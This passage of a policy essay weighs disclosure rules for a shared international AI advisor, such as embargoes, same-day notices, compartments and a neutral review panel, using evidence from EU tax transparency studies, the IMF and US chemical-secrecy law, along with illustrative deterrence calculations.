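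Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Corporate Transparency on Tax Avoidance*, found that reporting raised effective tax rates by 5 to 6 percentage points. They compared EU multinationals just above the €750 million reporting cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be alike in most ways except that only the larger firms have to report.

Almost all of this rise came from firms that had paid below-median rates without using tax havens. Among firms that combined low rates with subsidiaries in havens, which Tuinsma and colleagues regard as the most aggressive, the rise was much smaller and statistically weak. Firms that had already been paying high rates did not change. The threat of a better-informed tax authority seems to have deterred moderate avoiders, while the firms with the most to gain from avoidance largely carried on.

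Estimates for a wider range of firms are lower. Tuinsma and colleagues report that Felix Hugger found a rise of about one point when he compared all affected firms with unaffected ones before and after 2016. *Tax Compliance of Multinationals and Industry Concentration in the European Union* (Bajgar, Janský and Tuinsma, 2025) estimates a rise of one to two points. These estimates and the higher ones can both be right, because a comparison at the cutoff covers only firms with revenue near €750 million. Tax authorities probably already knew a good deal about the very largest firms' schemes. One to two points is the better figure for the average effect of a small audience.

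Some firms also have to publish their figures. European banks have published a simpler country-by-country report since the mid-2010s, and studies disagree about the effect. Aliprandi and colleagues found that the effective tax rates of exposed banks rose by about 3.6 percentage points. Overesch and Wolff also found a rise, mainly among banks with operations in tax havens. Joshi and colleagues found that banks moved less income for tax reasons, but their overall tax avoidance did not fall.

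If Overesch and Wolff are right, publicity changed the behaviour of the same group that private reports hardly affected. But the banks' reports gave tax authorities new information at the same time as they informed journalists and customers, so the studies cannot show which of these readers the banks feared.

A newer law separates the two audiences better. In June 2021 EU negotiators agreed that large multinationals must publish country-by-country reports, most of them by the end of 2026. Tax authorities had been receiving such reports privately for years, so the law mainly adds the public as an audience. *Corporate Responses to the Threat of Public Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026), a preliminary working paper, compared listed European firms above and below the law's size cutoff from 2019 to 2023 to see whether firms changed their behaviour before any of these reports became public.

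They found almost no change over all industries combined, but energy and utility companies showed a rise of about 8 points. The rise was larger among those that investors rate on environmental and social matters. Soffe and Incerti take such a rating as a sign that a firm cares about its reputation. Property companies also showed an increase, but the sample contained few large ones.

| Who could read the reports | Study | Firms compared | Change in effective tax rate (percentage points) |
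|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authorities | Tuinsma and colleagues | EU multinationals just above and just below the cutoff | +5 to +6 |
| Tax authorities | Bajgar and colleagues | All large EU multinationals and smaller firms | +1 to +2 |
| The public, from 2026 | Soffe and Incerti | Large and smaller listed firms in all industries studied | +0.2 to +0.7, not statistically significant |
| The public, from 2026 | Soffe and Incerti | Large and smaller energy and utility firms | About +8 |

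The energy result needs caution because in 2022 the EU told its member states to levy a temporary contribution on the surplus profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies, which may explain part of the rise. The link with reputation suggests that fear of publicity also played some part, although well-known firms also tend to be the biggest.

Banks did the opposite. The new law exempts them because they already publish their simpler reports. After 2021 the effective tax rates of large banks fell by 7 to 9 points relative to those of smaller banks, and the fall was smaller among banks that deal with ordinary customers. Soffe and Incerti suggest that campaigners had turned their attention to energy and property companies, so the banks expected less scrutiny. If so, fewer people were looking at the banks' figures even though they were as public as before. A shared advisor that published a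 thousand answers a week could have the same problem, because its members would worry only about the few that somebody was likely to read.

### Luxembourg's secret rulings

European governments had a more serious problem with a restricted audience before 2016. Luxembourg, like the United States, gave companies advance rulings on how it would tax them, but it kept the rulings secret. In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published hundreds of these rulings, which had been leaked from the accounting firm PwC and covered more than 340 companies. Some of these companies had paid less than 1% tax on profits they had moved to Luxembourg.

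Until then, only the company, its accountants and the Luxembourg tax office had seen a ruling, and all of them benefited from it. The governments losing tax could not see it. EU law already required countries to volunteer information when they had reason to think that another was losing tax, but it left that judgement to the country that had issued the ruling. Before 2016 member states exchanged virtually no information about such rulings, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021). The position would be much the same if an advisor's answer to a military question were disclosed only within a compartment that left out the target.

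After the leak, the EU stopped letting the issuing country decide whether to share a ruling. Since 2017, governments have had to share basic information about every new cross-border ruling for a company, now through a central directory open to all member states. The directory contains summaries, not full rulings, so it combines two of the restrictions considered for an advisor, summarised content and a limited audience.

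The European Commission runs the directory but receives neither the taxpayers' names nor the summaries. This is an odd gap, because the Commission can challenge a ruling as illegal state aid but has to ask governments for the details case by case. The system originally excluded rulings for private individuals, but a 2023 amendment brought in some of those for wealthy people, starting in 2026.

The auditors followed up ten directory entries in each of five countries (Cyprus, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain) to see how the countries used what they received. Of the 50 entries, the tax authorities had matched 36 to a taxpayer. Most of those went into a central database, and ten went to local offices. Only two led to any further work on somebody's taxes. None of the five countries routinely checked the entries for signs of avoidance.

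The vague summaries were part of the problem. Officials found it hard to know when to ask for more information, and had to show that they needed it when they did ask. That is hard to do when the summary has too little detail to supply a reason. Members sharing an AI advisor would have the same difficulty if they had to justify a complaint from a one-line description of a question.

Information that a country had asked for fared much better. The auditors examined 50 replies and found most of them relevant and timely enough to be useful, even though only 59% of replies across the EU arrived within the six-month deadline. They also examined 50 items that an official in one country had sent to another unprompted, thinking it would want to know, and found that the receiving country had reviewed and followed up every one.

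The samples were small and the auditors chose them partly by risk, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight, but the contrast is still striking. In both successful cases, somebody had a particular reason to think the information mattered to a particular country. In the directory, anyone could look, but nobody had been told to. This supports giving the target of a hostile question a right to be told, not just a right to look.

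The audit covered the years up to 2019, when a person had to read each entry. An advisor's members could have an AI model search every published answer within minutes for those that concerned their own country. This would solve the problem of volume, but it would not make a government willing to spend money or lose goodwill to follow up on the findings.

The auditors found that tax authorities also neglected the private country-by-country reports. Of 50 that the auditors followed up, the authorities had not used 30, and only two had led to further work on a firm's taxes. Yet these reports raised effective tax rates, apparently because firms responded to what a tax authority might do with a report rather than what it usually did. This is encouraging for the early years of a shared advisor, when nobody would know how closely the others were reading, but members would eventually notice if hostile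 questions had no consequences. The firms with the best tax advice may already have noticed how rarely the reports lead to further work.

### How much deterrence each restriction keeps

The effect of delay needs a separate estimate for each of the two routes to deterrence. The Czech drivers responded just as strongly after delays of up to three months. If governments discount the future by 2% a month, as assumed earlier, punishment would keep almost four-fifths of its deterrent value under a year's embargo, but only if the asker is still weak enough to punish by then.

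Deterrence by denial falls in proportion to how much of an answer's useful life passes before disclosure. For example, a one-year embargo preserves half of the deterrence if the answer is useful for two years, and none if it is useful for only six months. Criminology and game theory give no reason to expect better, because the asker still has sole use of the answer during the embargo.

The tax studies allow a very rough estimate of how much the size of the audience matters. Private reports raised effective tax rates by one to two points on average, and the prospect of publication added between 0.2 and 0.7 points. At face value, the small audience accounted for about 60% to 90% of the combined effect. But given the margins of error in Soffe and Incerti, publication could have added about two points, which would reduce the share to between a third and a half. For energy companies, the share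 would be a fifth at most. The estimate also adds up effects on different firms in different years. Full publication has barely begun, and firms may yet react more strongly when newspapers start ranking them.

Even the middle of that range would probably be too high for a hostile state. The governments that were losing tax could read the private reports, so the figure applies to a restricted audience that includes the party being harmed. Luxembourg before the leak is a better guide to what happens when that party is excluded, and the restricted audience there deterred almost nothing, as far as anyone can tell.

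The average also hides differences among multinationals. Private reporting had the least effect on those with operations in tax havens and low tax rates, the firms that most resemble a hostile asker. Like them, a government that wants an undetected military edge has more to gain than most, has probably thought about the risk, and can pay for good advice on how to avoid notice. Publicity may have worked better on banks of this kind, but banks fear losing customers, and a government planning an attack has no obvious equivalent fear.

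Finally, most of the avoidance in these studies was legal or close to it, and the gains were financial. A tax authority that discovers a scheme three years late can often still claim the tax with interest, so even a slow and careless reader poses some threat. The target of the military question has no such remedy if it first reads the answer after the asker's aircraft have crossed its border.

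## Do members still ask sensitive questions when answers may be disclosed?

Disclosure may deter members from asking the grid question as well as the military one, and the answer record would not show how many honest questions they chose not to ask.

The closest real-world case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which advises about 190 member countries on their economies and reports on each to the others. The *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024), an IMF staff paper on its disclosure rules, describes the IMF as both a "trusted advisor" and a "watchdog". A finance minister who wants useful advice about a failing bank has to tell IMF staff about the bank, and the same staff then write a report for other governments to read.

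### From private talks to public archives

The IMF discloses what it learns in stages, each with a larger audience.

| Stage | Who has access | When |
|---|---|---|
| Private talks | IMF staff | During a visit to the country |
| Staff report | The Executive Board, where about two dozen directors represent all the members | Before the Board discusses the country |
| Published report | Everyone | About two weeks after the discussion, on average |
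| Archives | Everyone | After 3 years for Board papers, 5 for Board minutes and 20 for most other records |

Officials can tell IMF staff things in confidence during the talks. Staff need the member's consent to pass these on, in some circumstances even to the Board. The government does not see a draft of the report before the Board does, because the IMF wants to avoid negotiating over its staff's conclusions. Officials may check only how the report describes their own views.

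Publication also needs the member's consent, though the IMF presumes that the member will agree. A member that wants a loan has less choice, since the IMF's managing director will not normally recommend one unless the member agrees to publish the report. A member can ask the IMF to delete highly market-sensitive material, such as the outlook for its exchange rate. It can also ask the IMF to delete details of an unannounced policy if early disclosure would seriously undermine the policy. Political embarrassment alone is not a valid reason for deletion.

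The IMF therefore already combines a restricted audience, an edited text and a delay. A member that holds back might be worried about any of the three.

### Satisfied officials who still held back

The best evidence on this reluctance comes from *The Role of the IMF as Trusted Advisor* (2013), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of the IMF's management. The evaluation used surveys, interviews with officials and IMF documents up to 2012, and concentrated on the years after the financial crisis began in 2007. In the survey, officials reported how satisfied they were with the IMF's handling of confidential information and whether concerns about confidentiality had inhibited them from seeking advice.

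About 95% were satisfied, but roughly a quarter said such concerns had inhibited them. The share was almost 60% in large emerging economies and in Asia.

Both answers can be true, because a minister can be satisfied with how the IMF handled the information it received and still have withheld more sensitive information. The withholding may even partly explain the satisfaction, since the IMF could not disclose what it was never told. Similarly, if the members of a shared advisor judged a disclosure rule by whether the operator had kept its promises, they could overlook the questions that the rule had deterred members from asking.

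Publication worried officials most. Officials from the G20, a group of large economies, also worried about disclosure to the IMF's Board, probably because its directors represent other governments, some of them rivals. Officials preferred to talk candidly during technical assistance, in which IMF experts help a country with a task such as tax reform, because they did not expect the IMF to disclose those talks. They may also have preferred it because governments request technical assistance for themselves, whereas regular reviews also check whether they are meeting their obligations to the IMF.

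The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also found that many governments would have liked to use the IMF as an informal sounding board for ideas they had not yet adopted, but were often reluctant because they did not know whether the IMF would disclose the conversation. The office thought clearer disclosure rules could help a good deal. If so, an advisor's members could reduce the reluctance somewhat, without keeping more answers secret, by telling each asker beforehand exactly who would read the answer and when.

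IMF staff argued in their *Staff Response to the Independent Evaluation Office Report* that the evidence did not support the recommendation to reduce concerns about disclosure, and that staff and officials were already "completely candid". They also pointed out that 65% to 85% of officials surveyed, depending on the subject, were willing to seek the IMF's advice. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office replied that its analysis was up to date and that the conflict between the roles of adviser and watchdog was central to it.

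The staff's evidence is weaker than it looks. If 65% to 85% of officials said they were willing to ask, 15% to 35% did not, which is roughly in line with the quarter who felt inhibited. Staff can also judge candour only in conversations that take place.

But some officials may have stayed away because they expected little from the advice. In a 2009 survey described in the evaluation's background studies, officials from large emerging economies saw little value in the IMF's regular reviews. An earlier evaluation, in 2007, found that governments also took advice on exchange rates from consultants, other governments and organisations such as the Bank for International Settlements. About two-thirds of officials in that evaluation thought the IMF had acted appropriately as a confidential adviser to their own country, but only 43% of those who had taken major exchange-rate decisions called its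 advice instrumental. A small worry about disclosure is enough to put someone off advice they consider routine, but it might deter fewer people from consulting an AI that could find every weak point in a power grid.

### The IMF now publishes almost everything

The IMF has become more open since the evaluation. It published 98% of its country staff reports from 2023, according to its *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026). Publication took 14 days on average, with 6 days for advanced economies and 16 for other countries. A few reports took far longer, including one on Türkiye that took 212 days.

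About 15% of the published reports had deletions. The share is 38% if we include the deletions the IMF has required since 2022, when it began removing some debt assessment results in case they upset markets. The 2024 review found no sign so far that these results were market-sensitive, but IMF staff wanted more experience before ending the practice.

The IMF approved 88% of deletion requests in 2023. Excluding mandatory deletions, the rate was 75%, up from 39% in 2022. These two rates are based on only 137 requests in 2023 and 80 in 2022, so a few difficult reports can change them. Still, an official deciding whether to mention a problem could not have been sure of getting it deleted later. If uncertainty itself discourages questions, a list of protected subjects might reassure members more than generous decisions on deletion requests would.

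The publication rate might be high because governments are comfortable with openness, or because they have learned what not to tell the IMF. The published reports would look much the same in either case, so the high rate does not show that governments have stopped worrying.

### What governments and staff said in 2023

For the 2024 review, the IMF surveyed its executive directors, its mission chiefs (the staff who lead its work on individual countries) and national authorities, mainly finance ministries and central banks. Only 74 of the 190 authorities it contacted replied, and those that trusted the IMF least may have been the least likely to answer.

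The IMF reports that 99% of the authorities surveyed think its rules protect candour, though 16% agreed only "slightly". About 48% said political sensitivities had watered down the reports on their countries, though 22% of all respondents said this had happened only slightly. In emerging economies, 61% reported some watering down, compared with 30% in advanced economies.

Among IMF mission chiefs, 47% said that the need to maintain good relations with the government had made it harder to write candidly, while 29% said the same about expecting the IMF to publish the report. Only 8% said that publication had been more than a slight constraint. Publication may therefore affect what officials tell the IMF more than it affects what the IMF writes about them. An AI advisor has no relationships with officials to protect, but the people who write its instructions might, and they could make its answers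 more tactful and less useful.

Only 4% of the responding authorities said the IMF applied its disclosure policy not at all evenly among members, but 37% of executive directors saw uneven treatment, down from 50% in 2013. The detailed results cover 19 directors, so 37% is seven people, and the drop since 2013 is two or three people.

The IMF re-examined about a fifth of the requests from 2019, 2021 and 2022 to delete text or correct ambiguous wording, to check for bias. It found six that it might have decided differently, all from emerging or low-income countries. It saw no convincing evidence of bias in so few cases, and it had approved deletions at similar rates across income groups. But governments decide what to say based on how they expect the IMF to treat them, so a government that believes its rivals get better protection could stay quiet whether or not that is true.

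An advisor could face more of this distrust. In the same survey, 61% of directors and 54% of mission chiefs thought the division of the world economy into rival blocs could make staff reports less even-handed. The IMF can point to years of decisions on deletions, but a new operator would have no such record, so members might want it to publish its approval rates for each member from the start.

### Would a longer delay help?

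The IMF offers little evidence on delays of a year or more, because most of its reports come out within weeks. The closest evidence comes from a question about whether releasing Board papers from the archives in less than three years would affect candour. Only 15% of authorities said it would, compared with 42% of directors.

The IMF concludes that the other 85% of authorities saw no effect. But the questionnaire asked people to mark the statements they considered accurate, so a blank could also mean they had no opinion. The IMF had also already published most of the recent papers on its website, so officials would have had little reason to worry about when the archive released them.

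Whether a delay reassures an honest asker probably depends on why the question is sensitive. Suppose a government asks how to devalue its currency. If investors find out beforehand, they may sell the currency and force the devaluation early. Once the government has devalued, there is little reason to keep the answer secret. But if it decides against devaluing, the answer could still alarm investors a year later. A minister who has asked about raising the pension age may want the answer to stay secret until after the next election.

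The currency question also shows a weakness of publishing summaries promptly. A one-line gist of the grid question reveals much less than the answer, but a gist of the currency question reveals nearly everything that matters, because "A asked how to devalue its currency" is enough to start the selling. If the operator published a gist of every question the same day, A would probably never ask this one.

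The IMF has recently moved towards shorter delays. In November 2024 its Board approved reforms under which the IMF normally issues a press release on a country's regular review within two business days, even if the full report comes later. A member that asks for more time to decide on publication now has 14 days, or 28 if it asks again. If it still has not objected, the IMF takes its silence as consent. Some directors thought that announcing a member's publication plans was inconsistent with voluntary publication, and 27 members have kept an option under which the IMF needs their explicit agreement.

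The IMF found that about 90% of the country papers that took more than 28 days to publish in 2018–22 had no request for changes outstanding by then. Most of the governments involved were evidently not still arguing about a sensitive passage, and the IMF suggests that politics and other local reasons explain the delays. The 2023 figures predate the reforms, so they cannot show whether faster publication has made officials more guarded.

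### Would a smaller audience help?

The 2013 evaluation gives more reason to think that a smaller audience would reduce reluctance, because officials worried most about publication. If only members saw an advisor's answers, they would at least avoid the reactions of voters, journalists and investors.

G20 members' concerns about the Board show the limit of this. A small audience can still include the government that an official least wants to inform. For the grid question, disclosure to one hostile neighbour may be worse than disclosure to a million people with no interest in attacking the grid. Choosing readers whom the asker trusts would solve this, but a compartment uses the same method to exclude the target of a military question.

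The United States Congress avoids choosing between disclosure and confidentiality by having separate research services with different rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, normally publishes its reports, but a lawmaker who requested one can ask for a delay of up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service writes confidential memos for individual lawmakers and committees. A 2018 law made it publish its general reports but exempted the memos. Lawmakers can therefore test half-formed ideas privately with the Research Service and go to the Accountability Office when they want the public to see an audit.

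This arrangement works for Congress because a lawmaker's private question seldom endangers other lawmakers. If a shared advisor offered both a public and a confidential service, honest governments would use the confidential one for questions about their grids and currencies, and hostile governments would use it for military questions. Members would need another way to catch the hostile questions, such as a neutral inspector who read the confidential answers. Officials already confide in IMF staff, which suggests that many honest governments could accept an inspector they trusted not to pass on their secrets.

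### Why an AI advisor might get fewer questions, or more

The IMF can learn a lot about a country even when that country's officials say little, because its members have agreed to reviews in which staff visit regularly and study economic data. A shared advisor might know a lot from public sources, but it would give no advice on a problem that nobody asked about. A government that is reluctant to discuss a problem could therefore get no answer from the advisor, whereas it would still get an IMF report, though a less useful one.

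An advisor's answer record would also reveal more than an IMF report, which gives the staff's view of an economy and does not normally transcribe a minister's informal remarks. The record would contain every question in the asker's own words, including ideas the asker considered briefly and dropped. The IMF's informal sounding board appeals to officials partly because they can think aloud there. Conversations with an advisor would not be off the record in the same sense, because a log would exist even if the operator sealed it.

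A government worried about disclosure might disguise its question instead of dropping it, for example by asking about an imaginary country with a similar power grid. The advisor might then miss a problem specific to the real grid, such as a faulty transformer, and give generic advice, which was also a common complaint about the IMF. The disguise would make the answer safer to disclose but less useful. It would also make honest questions look more like those of a hostile member trying to hide its target.

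Members with good alternatives could most easily avoid the shared advisor. Governments that could hire consultants or ask their peers did so, while the 2009 survey found that the IMF had the most influence in poor countries, which also relied on it for loans and debt relief. If a rich member had a private AI nearly as good as the shared one, it could take both its honest and its hostile questions there. Strict disclosure would then mainly affect members that could not afford an alternative. A shared advisor far better than any private system would keep more of its users, but a hostile member could also do more harm with it.

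Members cannot work out from the survey figures how many honest questions would go unasked, because the quarter of officials who felt inhibited might each have held back once in ten years or every month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 members each have 10 sensitive but honest questions a year. If a quarter of the members withhold one in five of their questions, 10 of the 200 go unasked. If 60% of the members do so, 24 go unasked.

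Suppose the rule also deters two hostile questions a year. To make the rule worthwhile, each hostile answer would have to do as much harm as 5 honest answers do good in the milder case, or 12 in the worse one. An answer that helped one country attack another could easily do that much harm. But these figures are averages, and some honest questions matter far more than others. If one of the lost questions was about a grid that later failed under attack, that loss alone might outweigh the benefit of deterring both hostile questions.

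The members could get better figures by testing disclosure rules on an early version of the advisor that was too weak to help with a military attack. The operator could randomly assign a rule to each month, announce it beforehand, and count the questions about grids, banks and other sensitive subjects. Some members would save awkward questions for a private month, so a drop in the public months would partly be due to postponed questions. Longer trial periods would reduce this problem, and officials could report in an anonymous survey what they had decided not to ask.

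## Which combination keeps the most deterrence for the least exposure

A trial like that can compare only the rules the members include, and they can include combinations of the four. Each rule has a different main weakness, so one can sometimes make up for another's.

| | Embargo | Summary release | Compartment | Dispute-triggered opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When others learn | After a set period | The same day | The same day | After a complaint, if there is one |
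| Who learns | Everyone | Everyone | Cleared members | An examiner, then the target |
| How much they learn | The full answer | The gist of the question | The full answer | The target gets the part on its own weaknesses |
| Who decides | Nobody, unless the asker wants an extension | Whoever writes the summary | Whoever grants clearance | The complainant, then the examiner |
| Main failure | Publication comes too late | The summary omits what matters | The target has no clearance | Nobody complains |
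| Battery question | Safe if the secret loses its value first | Safe if the gist leaves out the compound | Safe if no rival has clearance | Almost always safe |
| Grid question | Unsafe if repairs outlast the embargo | Fairly safe, though saboteurs learn that the owner is worried | Safe among allies, who can help with repairs | Safe unless an opened answer leaks |
| Military question | Deters if the embargo is short and the asker stays weak | Deters if enough readers recognise the purpose | Hardly deters | Hardly deters |

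Publishing a summary early and the full text after an embargo looks like the best combination. The summary may miss a well-disguised question, but the full text will eventually reveal it. The later release also restrains the summary's author, who knows that readers will compare the two. Project Zero already pairs an early notice with a later deadline.

### An embargo with an early notice

Suppose the operator publishes each full answer after 20 months. In the earlier invented example, the battery company needed its answer kept secret for only 18 months, so it loses nothing. The hostile asker still asks, because it gains 40 and expects a punishment worth about 32, which leaves it about 8 ahead.

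Now suppose the operator also sends every member a one-paragraph notice on the day of the answer, and that these notices expose 30% of hostile questions. An exposed asker gains nothing and pays the full penalty of 60. An asker that escapes notice is where it would have been under the embargo alone. Its expected net gain is therefore

0.3 × (−60) + 0.7 × 8 ≈ −12

and it does not ask. Without the embargo, the notices would have to expose about 44% of hostile questions to deter it. With the embargo, 12% is enough.

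The battery company still loses nothing from the later publication, but it may lose something from the notice, and the members have to count that loss too. A rival that reads "A asked for a cheaper material for its own car batteries" learns at least that A is unhappy with its present material. Without a notice, the embargo would have to be about 12.5 months long to deter as strongly, and the company would lose about 17. The notice is worth adding if the company would lose less than that from it.

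The calculation assumes that exposure ends the asker's gain. If the target cannot use the notice to get the same answer for itself, an exposed asker keeps its gain of 40 and loses 60. The total is then only just below zero.

It also assumes that the asker will still be weak enough to punish in month 20. The table relaxes this assumption. Its last column also adds a panel of inspectors who open one answer in five at random on the day of delivery and recognise 90% of the hostile questions they read.

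| Chance that the asker is too strong to punish by month 20 | Embargo alone | Embargo and notice | Embargo, notice and random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +8 | −12 | −21 |
| 50% | +24 | −1 | −12 |
| 80% | +34 | +5.5 | −6 |
| 100% | +40 | +10 | −3 |

If the asker has an even chance of escaping later punishment, the embargo and notice together barely deter, and at 80% they fail. Random opening restores deterrence because it raises the chance of a penalty before the asker has had time to grow strong. The last column probably overstates this deterrence, because it treats the notice and the inspectors as independent. A question that no reader of the notice recognised is likely to be one of the better disguised, and so harder for inspectors to recognise too. If they recognised only 45% of such questions, an asker certain to escape later punishment would make a net gain of about 4.

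### Questions that need review before an answer

Once a member has used a decisive answer to put itself beyond punishment, later disclosure cannot restrain it. Suppose the gain is worth 1,000 and the penalty for being caught in time is still 60. To deter the asker, the others would need a more than 94% chance of catching it before it acted. Even a same-day notice comes too late if the asker can use the answer within the hour.

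The operator should therefore hold back any answer that could be decisive, even against a single neighbour, until somebody has reviewed it. Software would have to find these answers and also check earlier answers given to the same member, since a member could collect a decisive plan in harmless-looking pieces. The reviewers could then release the answer, remove the method, refuse altogether, or give the answer to the target first, with time to make repairs.

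This kind of review works by prevention. A member that loses nothing by a refusal has no reason not to rephrase the question and try again, so the operator should log refused questions and send out notices of them as it does for other questions. The operator should also hold a potentially decisive answer until someone has reviewed it, whereas an embargoed answer is released if nobody acts.

Honest members would sometimes have to wait for a reviewer. A government whose power grid is failing may urgently need an answer to a question that looks like a plan to bring one down, so reviewers would have to be on duty at all hours.

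### Recent proposals with several layers

Most recent proposals for sharing information between AI powers cover which systems exist and what they can do. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would first monitor AI developments and share relevant information. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other each system's purpose and capabilities, while other countries began voluntary disclosures. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests exchanging the locations of major data centres and updates on internal AI capabilities, partly as groundwork for verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led project reassure its adversaries that it is hiding no training runs, using outside auditors and privacy-preserving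 monitoring modelled on the START nuclear treaties. Under any of these plans, a country could know what its rival's AI can do without knowing that someone had asked that AI about the country's radar.

Proposals for AI companies have more tiers of disclosure. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers publish high-level summaries of how they use their own models and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Some facts, such as which model family an internal model belongs to, would go to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay. Developers would report after every significant change and at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check the report.

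*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with employee-like access. It describes four levels of public disclosure and favours the fullest: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. The company could redact sensitive material but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. A shared advisor's reviewers could do the same for summaries, so that readers would know whether a deleted passage mattered even though they couldn't see it.

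### One full design

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a good way to describe a layered design. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

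A design for a shared advisor might look like this.

| Who | What they learn | When | What they may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asker | The full answer | At once, or after review if it may be decisive | Use it |
| All members | A notice with the asker, the owner of the system asked about, and the purpose | The same day | Ask for an explanation or complain |
| A neutral panel | The full text of answers it reviews or opens | Before release, after a complaint, or by lot | Report hostile questions and nothing else |
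| The target | The part that describes its own weaknesses | As soon as the panel finds a hostile question | Make repairs and seek a penalty |
| All members | The full answer | After 20 months, unless the panel has granted an exception | Anything lawful |

The panel would receive a sealed copy of every answer and open it only for one of the listed reasons. As with any dispute-triggered rule, the members could split the key so that no panellist can read an answer alone.

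This system handles the battery question with little trouble. The other members read a dull notice, the panel has a one-in-five chance of opening the answer, and the operator publishes the recipe only after it has lost its value.

After the grid question, A may have repaired only 35 of its 50 weak points by month 20. It can then ask the panel for an exception covering the other 15, and the operator publishes the rest of the answer.

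When a member asks the military question, the software finds that the answer describes gaps in B's radar. If the answer might be decisive, the panel reads it before the asker does. Otherwise, the notice naming B goes out, and B can complain that afternoon. The design avoids the excluded-target problem because B's right to the answer does not depend on clearance.

B might also want an exception. If B needs three years to replace its radar, publication in month 20 would show every other member how to get past the radar. Any member whose own weakness would be revealed should therefore be able to claim an exception. The only other ground for an exception should be that any reader could use the method to cause mass harm, as with a recipe for a weapon. Commercial value would not count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that preventing leaks has historically been crucial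 to verification when the leaks would create serious security risks, and less so when they would reveal trade secrets.

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, and each corresponds to something the advisor's members would have to build:

- Input privacy means that a system can process information without showing it to whoever runs the system. The software that screens answers should not let the operator's staff read them.
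- Output privacy means that readers cannot work backwards from what they receive. A notice about batteries should not let a rival reconstruct the recipe.
- Input verification shows that the information is genuine, which here means that A really asked the question and that the answer record is complete.
- Output verification shows that the processing was correct, for example that the software wrote A's notice with the same instructions as everyone else's.
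- Flow governance settles who may change the rules.

The members could already build parts of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, outputs and reasoning so that authorised parties can reconstruct what happened, and that deployers protect the logs from tampering. Checks against deletion are less mature. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) lists them among possible future features of such systems.

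An AI could do some of the panel's reading inside secure hardware. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, model an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it but fears that the buyer will take it without paying. They show that AI agents running in tamper-proof hardware can inspect the idea and settle the payment, so that the inventor can safely reveal it. In their model, however, the hardware can fully protect only secrets below a certain value. A list of gaps in an air-defence system could easily be worth more than that, since a hostile government would spend a great deal to break in.

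### Sorting questions by type

The design applies one rule to all questions, apart from early review and the exceptions. A company whose battery material stays valuable for five years would lose a lot under this rule. At 3 a month, publication in month 20 means it loses 120 over the remaining 40 months. The members could avoid this by sorting questions into types and giving commercial ones a five-year embargo.

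A hostile asker would then try to pass its question off as commercial. If it succeeded, it would keep the answer for its full useful life and face only a distant, heavily discounted penalty, so its expected net gain would be about 34. To deter it, the members would have to catch at least 36% of such disguised questions immediately, compared with 12% under the 20-month embargo with a notice. Both figures assume that the asker never becomes too strong to punish. Sorting saves honest companies a lot of money, but only if somebody can tell the types apart about three times as reliably as the embargo requires.

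*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same danger in its proposal for a leading AI conference. Evidence for a safety claim would be public, open to a confidential panel, or restricted entirely. The paper calls gaming of these tiers "a first-order failure mode", so reviewers would check an author's choice of tier and the panel could overrule that choice. If evidence is too sensitive even for the panel, an author could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The equivalent rule for a shared advisor would deny a member any answer that it will not let the panel read.

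Section 14 of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, under which companies apply for secrecy themselves, combines nearly all the rules in this comparison. A company that wants to keep a chemical's identity secret must give the public a generic name that describes its structure as specifically as possible without revealing the secret. State governments with suitable safeguards can see the full information, as can doctors who sign a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, a doctor gets the information first and signs afterwards. Protection normally lasts ten years, but some kinds of information, including manufacturing processes, sales figures and supplier names, need no justification and have no ten-year limit.

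The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review most claims that the identity of a chemical already on sale should be kept secret, and at least a quarter of other secrecy claims that are not exempt. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, it had decided 10,693 cases by April 2025. It approved every claim it reviewed in 6,483 of them, rejected every claim in 3,042, and approved some claims but rejected others in the rest. Companies had asked for more secrecy than the EPA would allow in about 39% of the decided cases. Some of those rejections may reflect poor paperwork, but the share is too high for an advisor's operator to accept members' own labels without checking them. In another 4,006 cases, the EPA did not have to decide whether secrecy was justified because it found every claim exempt from review.

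The early results looked quite different. National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* reproduces the figures for June 2019, when the agency had approved every reviewed claim in 523 cases and rejected every one in only 5. The EPA has since changed how it counts cases and may have decided the easy ones first, so the difference does not prove that it became stricter, but it suggests that members should not judge a panel by its first few hundred decisions.

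If the members do sort answers, they should sort them by something the software can find in the answer, such as whose weaknesses it describes, rather than by the asker's motive. An answer that describes nobody's weaknesses could qualify for the long commercial embargo. The panel would open some of these answers at random and move any that do not belong. The members would still have to accept mistakes about answers that describe a weakness indirectly, such as a report on radio conditions along a border.

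### What the notices add up to

One notice may be harmless, but two years of them could show that A's interest has moved from batteries to radar, that it asks more questions before each summit, and that it went quiet in March. Members' own AI models would find these patterns quickly.

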